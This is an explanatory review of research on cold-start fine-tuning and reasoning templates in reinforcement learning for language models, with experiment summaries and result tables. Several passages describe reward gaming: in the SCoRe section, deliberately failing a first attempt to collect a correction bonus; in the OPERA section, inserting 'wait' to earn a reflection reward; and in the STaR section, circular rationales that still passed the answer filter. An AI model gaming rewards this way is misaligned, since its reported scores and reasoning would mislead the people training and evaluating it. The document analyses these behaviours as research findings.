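DeepSeek-AI deliberately left out the cold start for R1-Zero because it hypothesized that human-defined reasoning patterns may limit exploration. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that human solutions often omit reflection and verification. R1-Zero's prompt did not specify what the thinking should contain.

During training, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Responses grew longer, and the model more often reconsidered its work and tried alternatives. At one stage, its use of the word "wait" suddenly jumped. In the published example, the model gets partway through an equation with nested square roots, writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and starts over.

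R1-Zero's output was also hard to read. It sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought, which DeepSeek-AI attributes to a base model trained mostly on those two languages. After its chain of thought, it gave an answer with no explanation. The rewards covered only correctness and tags, so training did not discourage any of this.

R1's cold start was meant to fix these faults. Another of the company's models, DeepSeek-V3, translated R1-Zero's thinking into the language of the question and wrote a short solution showing the key steps. The resulting examples had a fairly detailed style, including the conversational first-person voice. People contributed mainly this style, while the strategies came largely from R1-Zero's earlier round of reinforcement. R1 is therefore a poor test of whether human-designed strategies limit reinforcement.

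The first-person style lasted, and R1 tends to write "I" where R1-Zero wrote "we" or avoided pronouns. DeepSeek-AI warns that this vivid style mostly reflects the company's engineering and not a human-like mind. But reinforcement alone may not have preserved it. After the first round of reinforcement, the company fine-tuned again on the model's best responses, mixed with other material. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, puts this second set at about 800,000 samples, which presumably repeated the first-person style many times.

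Worked examples alone were not enough to keep the model to one language. Although the cold-start examples had already been cleaned of language mixing, DeepSeek-AI added a reward during reinforcement for the proportion of words in the target language, and accepted the slight loss of performance this caused. Evidently it did not trust a few thousand examples to keep the model's language consistent.

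The scores at each stage show where training on the worked examples lowered performance. CNMO is a Chinese high-school mathematics olympiad, and IF-Eval tests how well a model follows instructions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | GPQA Diamond | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 46.6 |
| R1 after the cold start | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 |
| R1 after first reinforcement | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
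| R1 after second fine-tuning | 78.1 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 78.1 |
| R1, final | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 |

R1 finished 1.9 points ahead of R1-Zero on AIME, which is less than one question, but 9.3 points behind on CNMO and 4.3 behind on GPQA. The two models differ in too many other ways to attribute these deficits to the cold start. R1-Zero's limit on response length doubled to 65,536 tokens late in training, and its accuracy jumped at that point, while R1's first round of reinforcement stopped at 32,768. R1 also had the language reward, the second fine-tuning and a final round that included general helpfulness. In addition, both models started from a base model already trained on many reasoning traces. The comparison is decent evidence that examples have a lasting effect on tone, but weak evidence that they limit what a model can solve.

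### Teaching a model to backtrack

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled experiment in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They trained two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. From 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, a player can make 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with low scores, and after 250 steps of PPO, Qwen solved about 60% of the games and Llama about 30%.

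A second language model counted how often each model verified a result, backtracked from a failing approach, set subgoals, and worked backwards from the target. Before any training, Qwen did all four more often than Llama. A Llama with 70 billion parameters showed these behaviors more often than the small one but still rarely backtracked.

Gandhi and colleagues then gave the models different cold starts, which they call priming. They instructed Claude 3.5 Sonnet to solve Countdown games using only certain behaviors, which produced five sets of 1,000 training examples. One set contained all four behaviors, another contained only backtracking, and the other three paired backtracking with one of the remaining behaviors. They also made two control sets. One had empty reasoning, and the other had as many meaningless placeholder tokens as the four-behavior examples had tokens of reasoning.

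Llama improved greatly after priming with backtracking, and matched or passed Qwen. After either control it stayed at 30 to 35%, so extra space for reasoning did not help without content to fill it. The empty examples also harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring behaviors it had used before. Here, even examples with almost no content clearly constrained reinforcement.

Llama did as well after training on a version of the four-behavior set that contained only wrong answers as it did after training on the ordinary set. A failed attempt at Countdown still contains many correct sums, comparisons with the target and decisions to try something else, and reinforcement can later select for the attempts that succeed. Wrong examples might do more damage in tasks where a wrong answer comes from a wrong method.

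When the examples taught Llama all four behaviors, reinforcement strengthened verification and backtracking but reduced subgoal setting and working backwards. When the examples paired one of the latter two with backtracking alone, that behavior persisted. Whether a taught strategy lasts seems to depend on which others it competes with, as the selection view would predict.

Qwen also changed its wording without priming. Earlier in training it wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it dropped the remarks and tried one combination after another until one worked. It probably still checked each combination but stopped writing out the checks.

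The Countdown examples taught the behaviors in one game, so Gandhi and colleagues tried to teach them more generally through extra pretraining. They picked mathematical web pages that contained the four behaviors, had a model rewrite them with separate sections for question, thinking and answer, and trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of the result. A control set had the same three-part format but came from pages that showed little of the behaviors. After reinforcement, the Llama trained on the first set matched Qwen and the one trained on the control set improved only a little, a difference that the shared format can't explain.

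The study tests only small models and uses only one game for reinforcement. It also lacks the most important condition for a comparison with prompts, a Llama that was merely told to backtrack. A model that almost never backtracks might well fail to follow the instruction, but the experiments didn't test this.

### Short solutions lower the ceiling

Some models develop behaviors such as verification and backtracking without priming. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models from the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek-Math and Qwen families directly with GRPO, using about 8,000 problems and rewarding only correct answers. Average accuracy rose in every model. In Mistral-Small-24B, verification and backtracking rose from nearly 0% to about 50% of responses. Qwen-2.5-7B and 32B showed these behaviors from the start and changed little, while Mistral-7B never developed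 them much. A cold start is evidently not always necessary, though it may be for some models.

The same team then tested a conventional cold start on Mistral-Small-24B. They fine-tuned it for 100 or 500 steps on about 15,000 short, high-quality solutions to school and competition problems, then continued with reinforcement. Both versions started ahead of the untouched base model but leveled off at lower accuracy and with shorter responses, and the 500-step version did worse than the 100-step one. Fine-tuning also lowered the peak rates of verification, backtracking and listing cases. In the 500-step version, verification and case-listing declined late in reinforcement. Examples unrelated to mathematics led to a similar conclusion.

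This is the best evidence that examples can constrain reinforcement, because the model and the later training were the same, and more training on the examples had a larger effect. The short solutions probably made the model check its work so rarely that reinforcement seldom had a chance to reward checking.

In the same project, complicated prompts made training unstable for the weaker models, so Zeng and colleagues gave those models simpler ones. When they penalized responses without a boxed answer, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed, and Qwen-2.5-7B later lost accuracy and wrote shorter reasoning. A strict format reward can therefore be as damaging as a bad cold start, at least for a model that has trouble following the format.

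The STILL-3 project found that long solutions are not always better. Chen, Min and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B two cold starts. One used about 5,000 hard problems with solutions synthesized to include reflection and verification. The other used about 50,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. The scores below are from before reinforcement.

| Cold start | MATH accuracy | MATH tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME tokens |
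|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 630 | 3.3% | 2,202 |
| 5,000 synthesized | 19.7% | 1,151 | 6.7% | 2,254 |
| 50,000 distilled | 82.9% | 5,078 | 33.3% | 15,507 |

The synthesized examples lengthened the model's responses but more than halved its accuracy on MATH. During reinforcement, its responses grew steadily longer and its accuracy recovered, although it needed more steps than the distilled model to reach comparable results. The poor cold start thus seems mainly to have slowed training. The distilled model's responses fluctuated in length or even became shorter as its accuracy rose. Reinforcement therefore moved the two models' response lengths roughly towards each other, which one would not expect if the examples had permanently fixed the length of reasoning.

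The result is hard to interpret beyond that, because the distilled set was ten times as large and came from a much stronger model. But it is consistent with Gandhi and colleagues' conclusion that accuracy just before reinforcement poorly predicts accuracy afterwards. *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter* (2026) cites a separate study with the same conclusion, in which the diversity or difficulty of the tasks mattered more.

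### An expert's habits

Copied behavior is easier to see in models that work with images and video, because researchers can count actions instead of interpreting phrases. In *VideoZoomer*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long videos. The model first sees 64 evenly spaced frames and can then call a zoom tool up to four times to look more closely at a chosen moment.

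The cold-start examples came from two stronger models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model trained only on these learned to call the tool at most once and then answer, whether or not the clip had helped. Ding and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the expert's dominant pattern. Reinforcement didn't correct it, and the average number of calls settled at about one per question.

To fix this, the researchers changed the examples. They collected the model's own wrong answers and asked the expert to find the mistake and carry on from there, sometimes with further tool calls. When they mixed these corrections into the cold start without increasing its size, the model made nearly two calls on average after reinforcement. The reinforcement was identical, so the change in examples alone had roughly doubled how often the final model looked again. Accuracy rose from 75.1% to 80.3% on a long-video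 reasoning test but fell from 70.1% to 67.9% on a test based on lectures.

Leaving out the cold start was worse still: the model scored 59.6% on the reasoning test, down from 70.8% before any training. It presumably had the same system prompt explaining the tool, and the same kinds of reward for correct format and for using the tool to reach a right answer. This is about as close as any of these experiments comes to comparing instructions with examples, and the instructions did not make up for the missing examples.

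Other video researchers found the opposite. In *VideoAuto-R1* (2026), a cold start on an existing set of reasoning traces lowered scores, and reinforcement barely repaired them:

| Training | VideoMME | MVBench | VideoMMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 67.1 | 54.7 |
| Cold start only | 60.1 | 64.0 | 53.8 |
| Cold start, then reinforcement | 61.7 | 64.3 | 53.5 |
| Reinforcement only | 66.1 | 71.2 | 56.4 |

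After the cold start, reinforcement raised scores by at most 1.6 points on any of the three benchmarks. The team dropped the cold start because they thought that modern base models hardly need to be taught an output format and that reasoning traces are often noisy.

The strength of the starting model explains part of the disagreement. Yu and colleagues trained four vision-language models with and without a cold start, using GRPO and DAPO. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty and discards groups of rollouts that are all correct or all incorrect. They averaged the models' scores on four tests of mathematics with images.

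| Model | Before training | Gain from cold start under GRPO | Gain from cold start under DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3 | +3.3 | +7.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1 | +4.5 | +3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5 | +3.4 | +1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9 | +1.0 | −0.1 |

The benefit almost disappears for the strongest model. Yu and colleagues explain that a weak model rarely produces right answers for reinforcement to reward, and that fine-tuning supplies some of them. Video tool use also fits this explanation, because a model that has never used the zoom tool is weak at that task even if it is good at others.

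The source of the examples matters too. Yu and colleagues took theirs from larger models in the same family, and accuracy on general visual tests fell further when they fine-tuned on reasoning from a less closely related source. *Plan Before Search* (2026) reports a similar result for models that search for information. One round of fine-tuning on examples close to the model's own style taught it to plan and made later reinforcement more stable, whereas examples from a 72-billion-parameter model could destabilize reinforcement even when they were well formed.

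### How many examples, and how varied

If examples constrain reinforcement, a large cold start should eventually do more harm than a small one. *SPEAR* (2026) found a pattern that fits this when it split competition problems between fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on a teacher's solutions and training it with reinforcement. The final score was highest with 30% of the data used for fine-tuning and declined gradually beyond that. *SPEAR* suggests that too much imitation reduces exploration. But every problem moved into the cold start was one fewer for reinforcement, so the decline could equally come from less reinforcement. SimpleRL-Zoo's comparison of 100 and 500 steps does not have this limitation.

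The variety of worked examples may matter more than their number. Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, kept the number of examples fixed and changed only how much their reasoning differed. A program labeled the steps in each correct solution and summarized their types, order and overall path. From the same pool, the researchers selected one set of solutions with widely different paths and another with very similar ones. They fine-tuned OLMo3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on each set, then trained both versions with the same reinforcement on 384 kinds of puzzle.

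The model with varied examples did much better. On the 321 kinds of puzzle that neither cold start had covered, its pass@8 was 16.9 points higher, even though both models had since trained on all of them during reinforcement. Overall, it solved 1,133 questions that the other model missed, and missed only 53 that the other solved. Based on the published overlap, it solved about 2,300 questions in total, compared with about 1,200 for the other. It also did better on problems harder than any in either stage of training.

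Varied examples can come from one teacher as well as from several. When a single model wrote every candidate solution, selecting varied ones still raised average pass@8 on ten mathematics benchmarks by 3.4 to 6.2 points, depending on the number of examples.

The gain in this experiment is probably larger than most developers would see, because the comparison set was deliberately repetitive. But varied selection also beat random selection on three public collections, which is a fairer test. The puzzle results for OLMo3-7B come from single runs, and the labeling program can pick up differences in wording as well as strategy, so strategy may not account for the whole difference.

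Zhang and colleagues propose that variety helps because it gives reinforcement more questions with both right and wrong rollouts, the only kind from which GRPO learns. Before reinforcement, they sampled each of two models eight times on each of 64 mathematics questions. The varied model had mixed results on 35 questions (54.7%) and the other on 30 (46.9%). The explanation is sensible, but a difference of five questions is weak support for it. The main result still shows that two cold starts of equal size can produce models with very different abilities, and that the same reinforcement does not necessarily remove the difference.

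Bad wording in the worked examples can also persist. *HaPRL* (2026), which trains an agent to search through images, started with 7,267 examples and removed about 700 dominated by repeated long sentences or stock phrases for recovering from mistakes, after finding that such phrases persisted through fine-tuning and reappeared as endless loops in the model's rollouts. Low error on the examples did not rule out these loops, so *HaPRL* chose the starting model for reinforcement by inspecting its behavior on 20 new questions.

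### What developers do now

Most recent recipes still include a cold start, which *Falcon-H1R* (2026) calls part of the "current paradigm". That paper discards mathematics solutions that lack a boxed final answer, so almost all the solutions used before reinforcement have one. *StructReward* (2026) goes further and rewrites each of 5,000 examples as a single thinking block with numbered steps and a boxed result in each. This layout lets a program find and grade the steps, but the paper states that it is not evidence of good reasoning.

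Many developers do only light fine-tuning on worked examples before reinforcement. Zhang and colleagues list DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM-4.5, Meta and Qwen among them. A survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), concludes that the structure and quality of examples matter more than their number and that adding more can hurt. Tang and colleagues left human-written reasoning examples out of Ring-Zero entirely. *iCoder-27B* (2026) describes a model for industrial programming whose developers aimed for a minimal cold start, on tasks where the base model had no verified success. Without examples, reinforcement would have had few or no successes to learn from on those tasks.

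## Do drafting, self-critique and planning templates survive training?

The outline of a template usually survives training, often because the training setup enforces it, but what the model does within that outline is less stable. In one experiment, a model trained with a template for correcting mistakes ended up correcting none. In another, a model first learned to summarize from a second model, and reinforcement then made its own summaries more useful to it than the second model's.

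### Ten examples, copied forward

A template can start from very few worked examples, because a model can write more of its own. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, described an early version of this *self-training*. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The process had five steps:

1. The researchers placed ten questions with written-out reasoning before each training question. The model then wrote its own reasoning, called a *rationale*, and an answer.
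2. A program kept the rationales that led to the right answer.
3. Where the model had failed, the researchers marked the right answer in the question as a hint and let it try again. If it now reached that answer, they kept the rationale and deleted the hint, as if the model had needed no help.
4. They fine-tuned the original GPT-J on everything they had kept.
5. The fine-tuned model attempted the questions again, and the cycle repeated until accuracy stopped improving.

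Accuracy rose from 36.6% with the ten examples alone to 72.5%. By the end, the training set built from those examples contained about 8,400 rationales, covering 86.7% of 9,741 questions.

Zelikman and colleagues point out that the loop approximates reinforcement learning with this gradient:

∇J = Σᵢ E[ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) · ∇ log p(ŷᵢ, r̂ᵢ | xᵢ) ]

Here xᵢ is a question, yᵢ its correct answer, and r̂ᵢ and ŷᵢ are the rationale and answer the model sampled. The term 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so wrong responses contribute nothing.

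The style of the first examples could spread to the trained model because the ten examples preceded the question in every round, the model also imitated them in its hinted attempts, and fine-tuning trained it on the results. One example begins with what the answer "should be", compares the choices and concludes with "Therefore". The trained model's rationales generally had a similar structure.

Filtering can change this style only where the style affects the answer, and the filter was weak on CommonsenseQA. Each question has five choices, so a random guess passes 20% of the time. Hints presumably weaken the filter further, because they show the model the correct answer. In one recurring failure, the model followed the template and reached the right answer without giving an argument. It wrote that the answer must have some property, asserted that its choice had that property, and concluded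 that the choice was correct.

More random sampling made this worse. It produced more correct answers from wrong reasoning, and in long-number addition, the written working eventually became meaningless.

On grade-school mathematics, the filter allowed the model's procedure to change. The model used the same number of calculation steps as the human solution in 53% to 57% of cases, and usually fewer in the rest. Sometimes it merely skipped steps, but it also found some different solutions. In one case, it ignored redundant information and solved a seven-step problem in one step.

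Zelikman and colleagues also tried leaving the ten examples out of the later sampling rounds. The rationales then seemed to drift further and further from the original style, while final accuracy hardly changed. Fine-tuning alone was evidently not enough to preserve the style, which had depended in large part on the examples in the prompt. Zelikman and colleagues recommend keeping the examples when a developer wants a consistent style. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) proposes using a similar loop to teach broader reasoning strategies.

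### Judging only the final response

STaR needs a stored answer to check against, which most writing tasks don't have. *Thinking LLMs* (2024) uses a judge model instead. It trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which normally answers directly, with two prompts. Under the generic prompt, the model had to write down its thought process before responding. Under the more specific one, it had to draft a response and evaluate the draft before giving its final response.

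The model wrote eight outputs for each instruction, and the judge scored the final responses without seeing the thoughts. The researchers paired the outputs with the best and worst responses, keeping the thoughts in both. A method called *direct preference optimization* then made the better output more likely relative to the worse one. Training therefore favored thoughts that came before good responses, whether or not the thoughts had helped.

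The table compares both prompts with a model trained in the same way but without thoughts. The scores are win rates on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which test how well a model follows instructions.

| Prompt | AlpacaEval before | AlpacaEval after four rounds | Arena-Hard before | Arena-Hard after four rounds | Characters per thought before | Characters per thought after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
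| No thoughts | 24.9% | 48.4% | 20.6% | 32.2% | – | – |
| Generic thoughts | 17.3% | 50.2% | 14.1% | 31.8% | 815 | 314 |
| Draft and evaluation | 16.4% | 50.8% | 12.4% | 37.3% | 2,125 | 1,494 |

Both prompts made the untrained model worse, as did most of the prompts in the five-prompt study. After training, their AlpacaEval scores differed by only 0.6 points, which means little on about 800 questions. The draft prompt did better on Arena-Hard, where the generic prompt gave no advantage over the model without thoughts. Most of the draft prompt's lead over that model appeared in the last round.

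The generic thoughts shrank by 61% during training and the drafts by 30%, so the drafts went from 2.6 to 4.8 times as long as the generic ones. Training also strengthened the template beyond what the prompt required. The prompt had asked for one round of drafting and evaluation, but the model learned to write several. Sometimes it lost track during these rounds and never gave a final answer.

The markup's survival is less informative, because outputs that broke the required format went into training as rejected examples. The prompt also stayed in place throughout, as in the five-prompt study, so the drafting may depend on the instruction.

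A published example raises doubts about how much the evaluation contributed. Asked for the smallest dog breed, the model drafted an answer naming the Chihuahua. In its evaluation, it questioned whether this was right and suggested adding interesting facts. The final response still named the Chihuahua, and added that exceptional specimens can be as small as 10 inches tall, which is taller than the average of 6 to 9 inches it had just given.

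A test on grade-school mathematics suggests that the drafts had some use. When the models were told to output only the number, so that any working had to go in the thoughts, the draft model solved 43.4% of the problems and the generic model 10.2%. Perhaps the generic thoughts had become too short to hold a calculation. But with the usual wording, the generic model solved more, 78.5% against 70.6%, and only 2.2% of the training instructions were mathematical, so the test is weak evidence for either template.

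### A second attempt that corrects nothing

Self-critique can be tested more directly by counting the mistakes it fixes. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), using a two-attempt template. The model solves a problem, receives a fixed message saying there might be an error, whether or not there is one, and then writes a second solution.

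"Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning" first tested two ways of fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on its own outputs for MATH problems. One followed STaR and kept only the cases where the model had corrected a wrong answer. The other built artificial corrections by pairing a wrong solution with a right one. The paper then repeated both with added examples in which both attempts were right, to discourage needless changes.

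| Training | First attempt correct | Second attempt correct | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Successful corrections, plus right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Artificial corrections | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Artificial corrections, plus right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

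In the last row, the model no longer corrected its first attempt. It still wrote a second attempt every time, but this never changed whether the answer was right. The two-attempt format could not have disappeared, because the researchers supplied the message between the attempts.

The first row helps explain why. Before training, revising an answer lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points on average, so the easiest way to improve was to stop revising. Kumar and colleagues measured how much the text changed between attempts and found that the fine-tuned models often made no edits at all. The training examples also contained an earlier model's mistakes. As training continued, the model became better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts but worse at correcting its own.

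Ordinary reinforcement can also teach a model to make only superficial changes in its second attempt. If the reward depends on the final answer, copying a correct first attempt earns as much as repairing a wrong one, so the model can raise its reward by improving the first attempt instead.

Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, tries to prevent this in two stages. The first stage trains the model to improve its second attempt while a penalty keeps the first attempt close to the original model's. The penalty stops all the improvement from happening in the first attempt. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement from the first to the second.

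Suppose each correct attempt earns 1 point, fixing a mistake earns an extra half point, and spoiling a right answer loses half a point. Two right answers earn 2 points. Going from wrong to right earns 1.5 points and going from right to wrong earns 0.5, where each would otherwise earn 1. This scoring encourages the model to learn when to revise. If the bonus were more than 1 point, however, the model could earn more by deliberately failing the first attempt and then correcting it than by being right twice.

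Reinforcement preserved the purpose of the self-critique template only after researchers designed the training to protect it. The base model lost 11.2 points on MATH when it revised its answers. SCoRe improved that change by 15.6 points, so the trained model must have gained about 4.4 points by revising. In one published example, the first attempt gave the remainder of 192 divided by 7 as 1, and the second reworked the calculation and got the correct answer, 3.

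### A summary the model depends on

More recent work teaches a model a template through examples, trains it further with reinforcement learning, and then replaces parts of the template to see what each contributes. In *InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the model reasons for a few thousand tokens, writes a summary, and starts again with only the question and that summary. When it is ready to answer, it writes a conclusion instead of a summary.

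For the cold start, they cut existing reasoning traces into segments of at most about 6,000 tokens and had a second model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, summarize them. They also trained versions on ordinary, unbroken reasoning, then applied GRPO to both kinds. The reward depended on the final answer, and every round of a rollout received the same advantage, so an early summary got credit if the model eventually succeeded.

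Both formats were tested before and after reinforcement, so the two contributions can be separated. The averages cover four benchmarks in mathematics and science.

| Model | Format | AIME 2024 before reinforcement | AIME 2024 after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | Ordinary | 26.7% | 38.8% | 41.7% | 47.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | With summaries | 29.5% | 50.9% | 44.1% | 54.0% |
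| 4 billion parameters | Ordinary | 44.1% | 50.3% | 53.8% | 57.1% |
| 4 billion parameters | With summaries | 43.7% | 52.3% | 53.7% | 58.7% |

Before reinforcement, the template raised the smaller model's average by only 2.4 points and left the larger model's almost unchanged. After reinforcement, its advantage was 6.7 points for the smaller model but only 1.6 for the larger one, so the benefit may not carry over to stronger models.

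Some of that advantage could come from having more room to think. In testing, the models with summaries could use up to ten rounds of about 8,000 tokens, while the others had a single limit of about 32,000. Yan and colleagues also trained a version that earned less for using more rounds. A correct answer after n rounds received

1 − ((n − 1)/5)²

which is 1 for a single round, 0.84 for three and 0.36 for five. The smaller model then averaged 13,100 tokens on AIME 2024 and scored 44.0%. The model with the ordinary format used 18,300 tokens and scored 38.8%, so extra length cannot be the whole explanation.

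To find out what reinforcement learning had changed within the template, Yan and colleagues controlled parts of the smaller model's summarization during testing. They either interrupted the model at a fixed or random point to make it write a summary, or had Qwen3-4B-Instruct write the summaries.

| Test condition | AIME 2024 before reinforcement | AIME 2024 after |
|---|---|---|
| Model chooses the moment and writes the summary | 29.5% | 50.9% |
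| Interruption after 5,000 tokens | 28.4% | 48.4% |
| Interruption at a random point | 28.5% | 47.9% |
| Second model writes the summary | 32.4% | 48.4% |

In the last row, the model did better with someone else's summaries before reinforcement and with its own afterward. This suggests that before reinforcement it had learned to produce the format without learning what to put in it. The differences are small for a test with 30 questions, but the same reversal appeared on AIME 2025 and on a third competition. Interrupting the model at the wrong moment also did more harm after reinforcement.

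With the second model's summaries, the reinforced model still scored 48.4%, about 19 points above its starting score. Most of the improvement apparently came from better reasoning within each round, and a smaller part from writing better summaries for itself.

Yan and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why fine-tuning is not enough. They define the best summary S as the one that minimizes

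I(S; R | Q) − β · I(S; A | Q)

where Q is the question, R is the reasoning so far and A records whether the final answer is correct. I(S; R | Q) measures how much the summary reveals about the reasoning once the question is known, and I(S; A | Q) how much it reveals about success. The formula favors short summaries that keep what matters. Fine-tuning only imitates the second model's summaries, whether or not they lead to a right answer, so it does not optimize the second term.

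That point is fair, but under this definition a summary that reliably signals failure is as informative about A as one that leads to success. If a model is always right, A never varies, so the second term is zero. The replacement tests are better evidence that reinforcement improved the summaries.

This template was also harder to bypass than Kumar and colleagues'. In theirs, the model could see its whole first attempt while writing the second, so it could easily copy it. In the summary cycle, the model loses its earlier reasoning, so an empty summary would force it to start over. It could avoid summaries by answering in the first round, but the length limit makes that difficult on hard problems.

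It is unclear whether a model would invent such a cycle without examples. Yan and colleagues think the cold start is practically indispensable. Training collapsed in both of their reinforcement learning runs without one, but those runs used the ordinary format.

### Reflection at set words

*OPERA* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) built a template around words such as "wait", "but" and "let me think", mainly for creative writing, where there is no single right answer to check. To make cold-start examples, a model reasoned until it produced one of these words, then wrote several possible continuations. A program kept the one with the lowest *perplexity*, meaning the one most predictable to the model. This was repeated until the reasoning ended, and the process produced 20,000 examples.

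Reinforcement then paid for the same behavior. For writing tasks, the reward was

0.3 · R_ppl + 0.7 · tanh(m/2)

R_ppl is the share of other rollouts for the same prompt that raised the likelihood of a reference text less than this one did. The variable m is the number of reasoning steps that contain a preset word and make the reference text more likely. One such step earns 0.32, two earn 0.53 and three earn 0.63, so endless reflection adds little reward.

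The model can earn the reward for reflection by putting "wait" in front of a step that would have helped anyway. As with rewarded tags, if the prescribed words survive training, that is therefore poor evidence about what the model is doing.

Jiang and colleagues also tested reinforcement without the cold start. Together with their main results for Qwen3-8B, this separates the two stages on two writing benchmarks:

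| Starting point | Creative Writing V3, no reinforcement | Creative Writing V3, reinforcement | WritingBench, no reinforcement | WritingBench, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.3 | 67.2 | 75.1 | 76.1 |
| Cold start with set words | 71.9 | 72.9 | 76.6 | 78.2 |

On Creative Writing V3, the cold start raised the score by about 6 points and reinforcement raised it by 1 to 2, which is within the reported spread of the scores. On WritingBench, the cold start and reinforcement contributed similar amounts. Without the cold start, the model still finished slightly above where it began on both tests, although Jiang and colleagues say that its performance collapsed. The model, Qwen3-8B, already wrote out its reasoning before this training.

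The cold start mattered far more for Llama-3.1-8B, raising its WritingBench score from 49.6 to 71.3. Reinforcement then added less than a point, but it ran for only 26 steps, which left little time to change what the model had learned from the cold start.

The cold start contained much more than a few set words, so Jiang and colleagues removed its parts one at a time. Without the words, Qwen3-8B scored 71.7 on WritingBench after fine-tuning, below the original model's 75.1. With the words but without the search for predictable continuations, it scored 70.6. The benefit came from combining the words with the search, and a developer who only added "wait" to a set of examples might make the model worse.

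The reward for reflection had a smaller effect. Without it, the final model lost 1.6 points on Creative Writing V3 and 1.0 on WritingBench. On a third test, which asks for text in a particular style or form, the score fell from 49.8 to 41.6, almost exactly its level before reinforcement learning. But scores on that test had a standard deviation of about 10 points.

### Kept, emptied, repurposed or dropped

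Whether a template "survived" depends on whether each part still appears, and whether it still does its job. There are four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | What happens to the part | Reported case |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | It appears and does its original job | Summaries in Yan and colleagues' reinforced model |
| Emptied | It appears but has no useful effect | Second attempts in Kumar and colleagues' model trained on artificial and right-to-right examples |
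| Repurposed | It appears but does a different job | Examples tags in Taveekitworachai and colleagues' study, which came to hold ordinary derivations |
| Dropped | It no longer appears | Required tags in Lu and colleagues' model, once they stopped rewarding them |

Reading a few transcripts is often enough to see that the model has dropped or repurposed part of a template. It is harder to tell whether a part that remains still helps the model reason, because it can look convincing either way. Researchers have to delete or replace the part and measure what changes, as Yan and colleagues did with the summaries. The planning prompt in the five-prompt study is hard to classify because counts of plans don't show whether the plans helped.

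The evidence that models drop these templates is the weakest, because Lu and colleagues gave no counts. The drift in Zelikman and colleagues' rationales is an even weaker example because it was gradual and concerned style more than structure. In both cases, the models departed from the format after the researchers removed something that had maintained it.

The outcome can also vary within a single model. GPT-J used much the same layout for sound and circular arguments, so its template survived with sound reasoning on some questions and only as a layout on others.

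## Can training produce strategies the starting model rarely shows?

In small controlled experiments, reinforcement learning has made some strategies common that the starting model almost never produced. Each of these strategies combined steps the model already knew, and nobody appears to have shown that training can produce one that doesn't. Researchers disagree about whether such strategies are new, partly because they define "new" differently.

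### Three meanings of "new"

A language model gives every token some probability, however small, so every finite response has some chance of appearing, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues point out in *The Invisible Leash?* (2025). Training therefore almost never produces a strategy that is new in the strictest sense, meaning one to which the starting model gives zero probability. Sampling settings can create exceptions. If a developer restricts sampling to the five most likely tokens at each point, a strategy that begins with the sixth cannot appear until training moves that token into the top five.

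A strategy can also count as new if the starting model uses it too rarely for it to appear in a given number of attempts. If n independent attempts at a problem all fail, the true success rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n) with 95% confidence. This upper bound is about 1 in 340 after 1,024 failures and 1 in 2,700 after 8,192.

How rare a strategy is also depends on the prompt. *The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) reports that ordinary sampling mostly produces one or a few strategies per problem, but that plain instructions can reliably bring out others. A strategy that looks new under the training prompt may therefore be common under a different one.

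Finally, a strategy can be a new combination of known steps. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studies this in the number game Countdown and represents each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, models solved games with more numbers than they had trained on and used tree shapes they had not seen. The models remained weak on expressions nested to the right, such as a − (b − (c − d)).

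### What a model never samples

GRPO gets no signal from a question on which every rollout fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "optimization dead zone", because the model learns least from the problems that most need a new strategy. Wu and colleagues prove that even when some rollouts succeed, the ideal result of training only reweights responses that the starting model could already produce.

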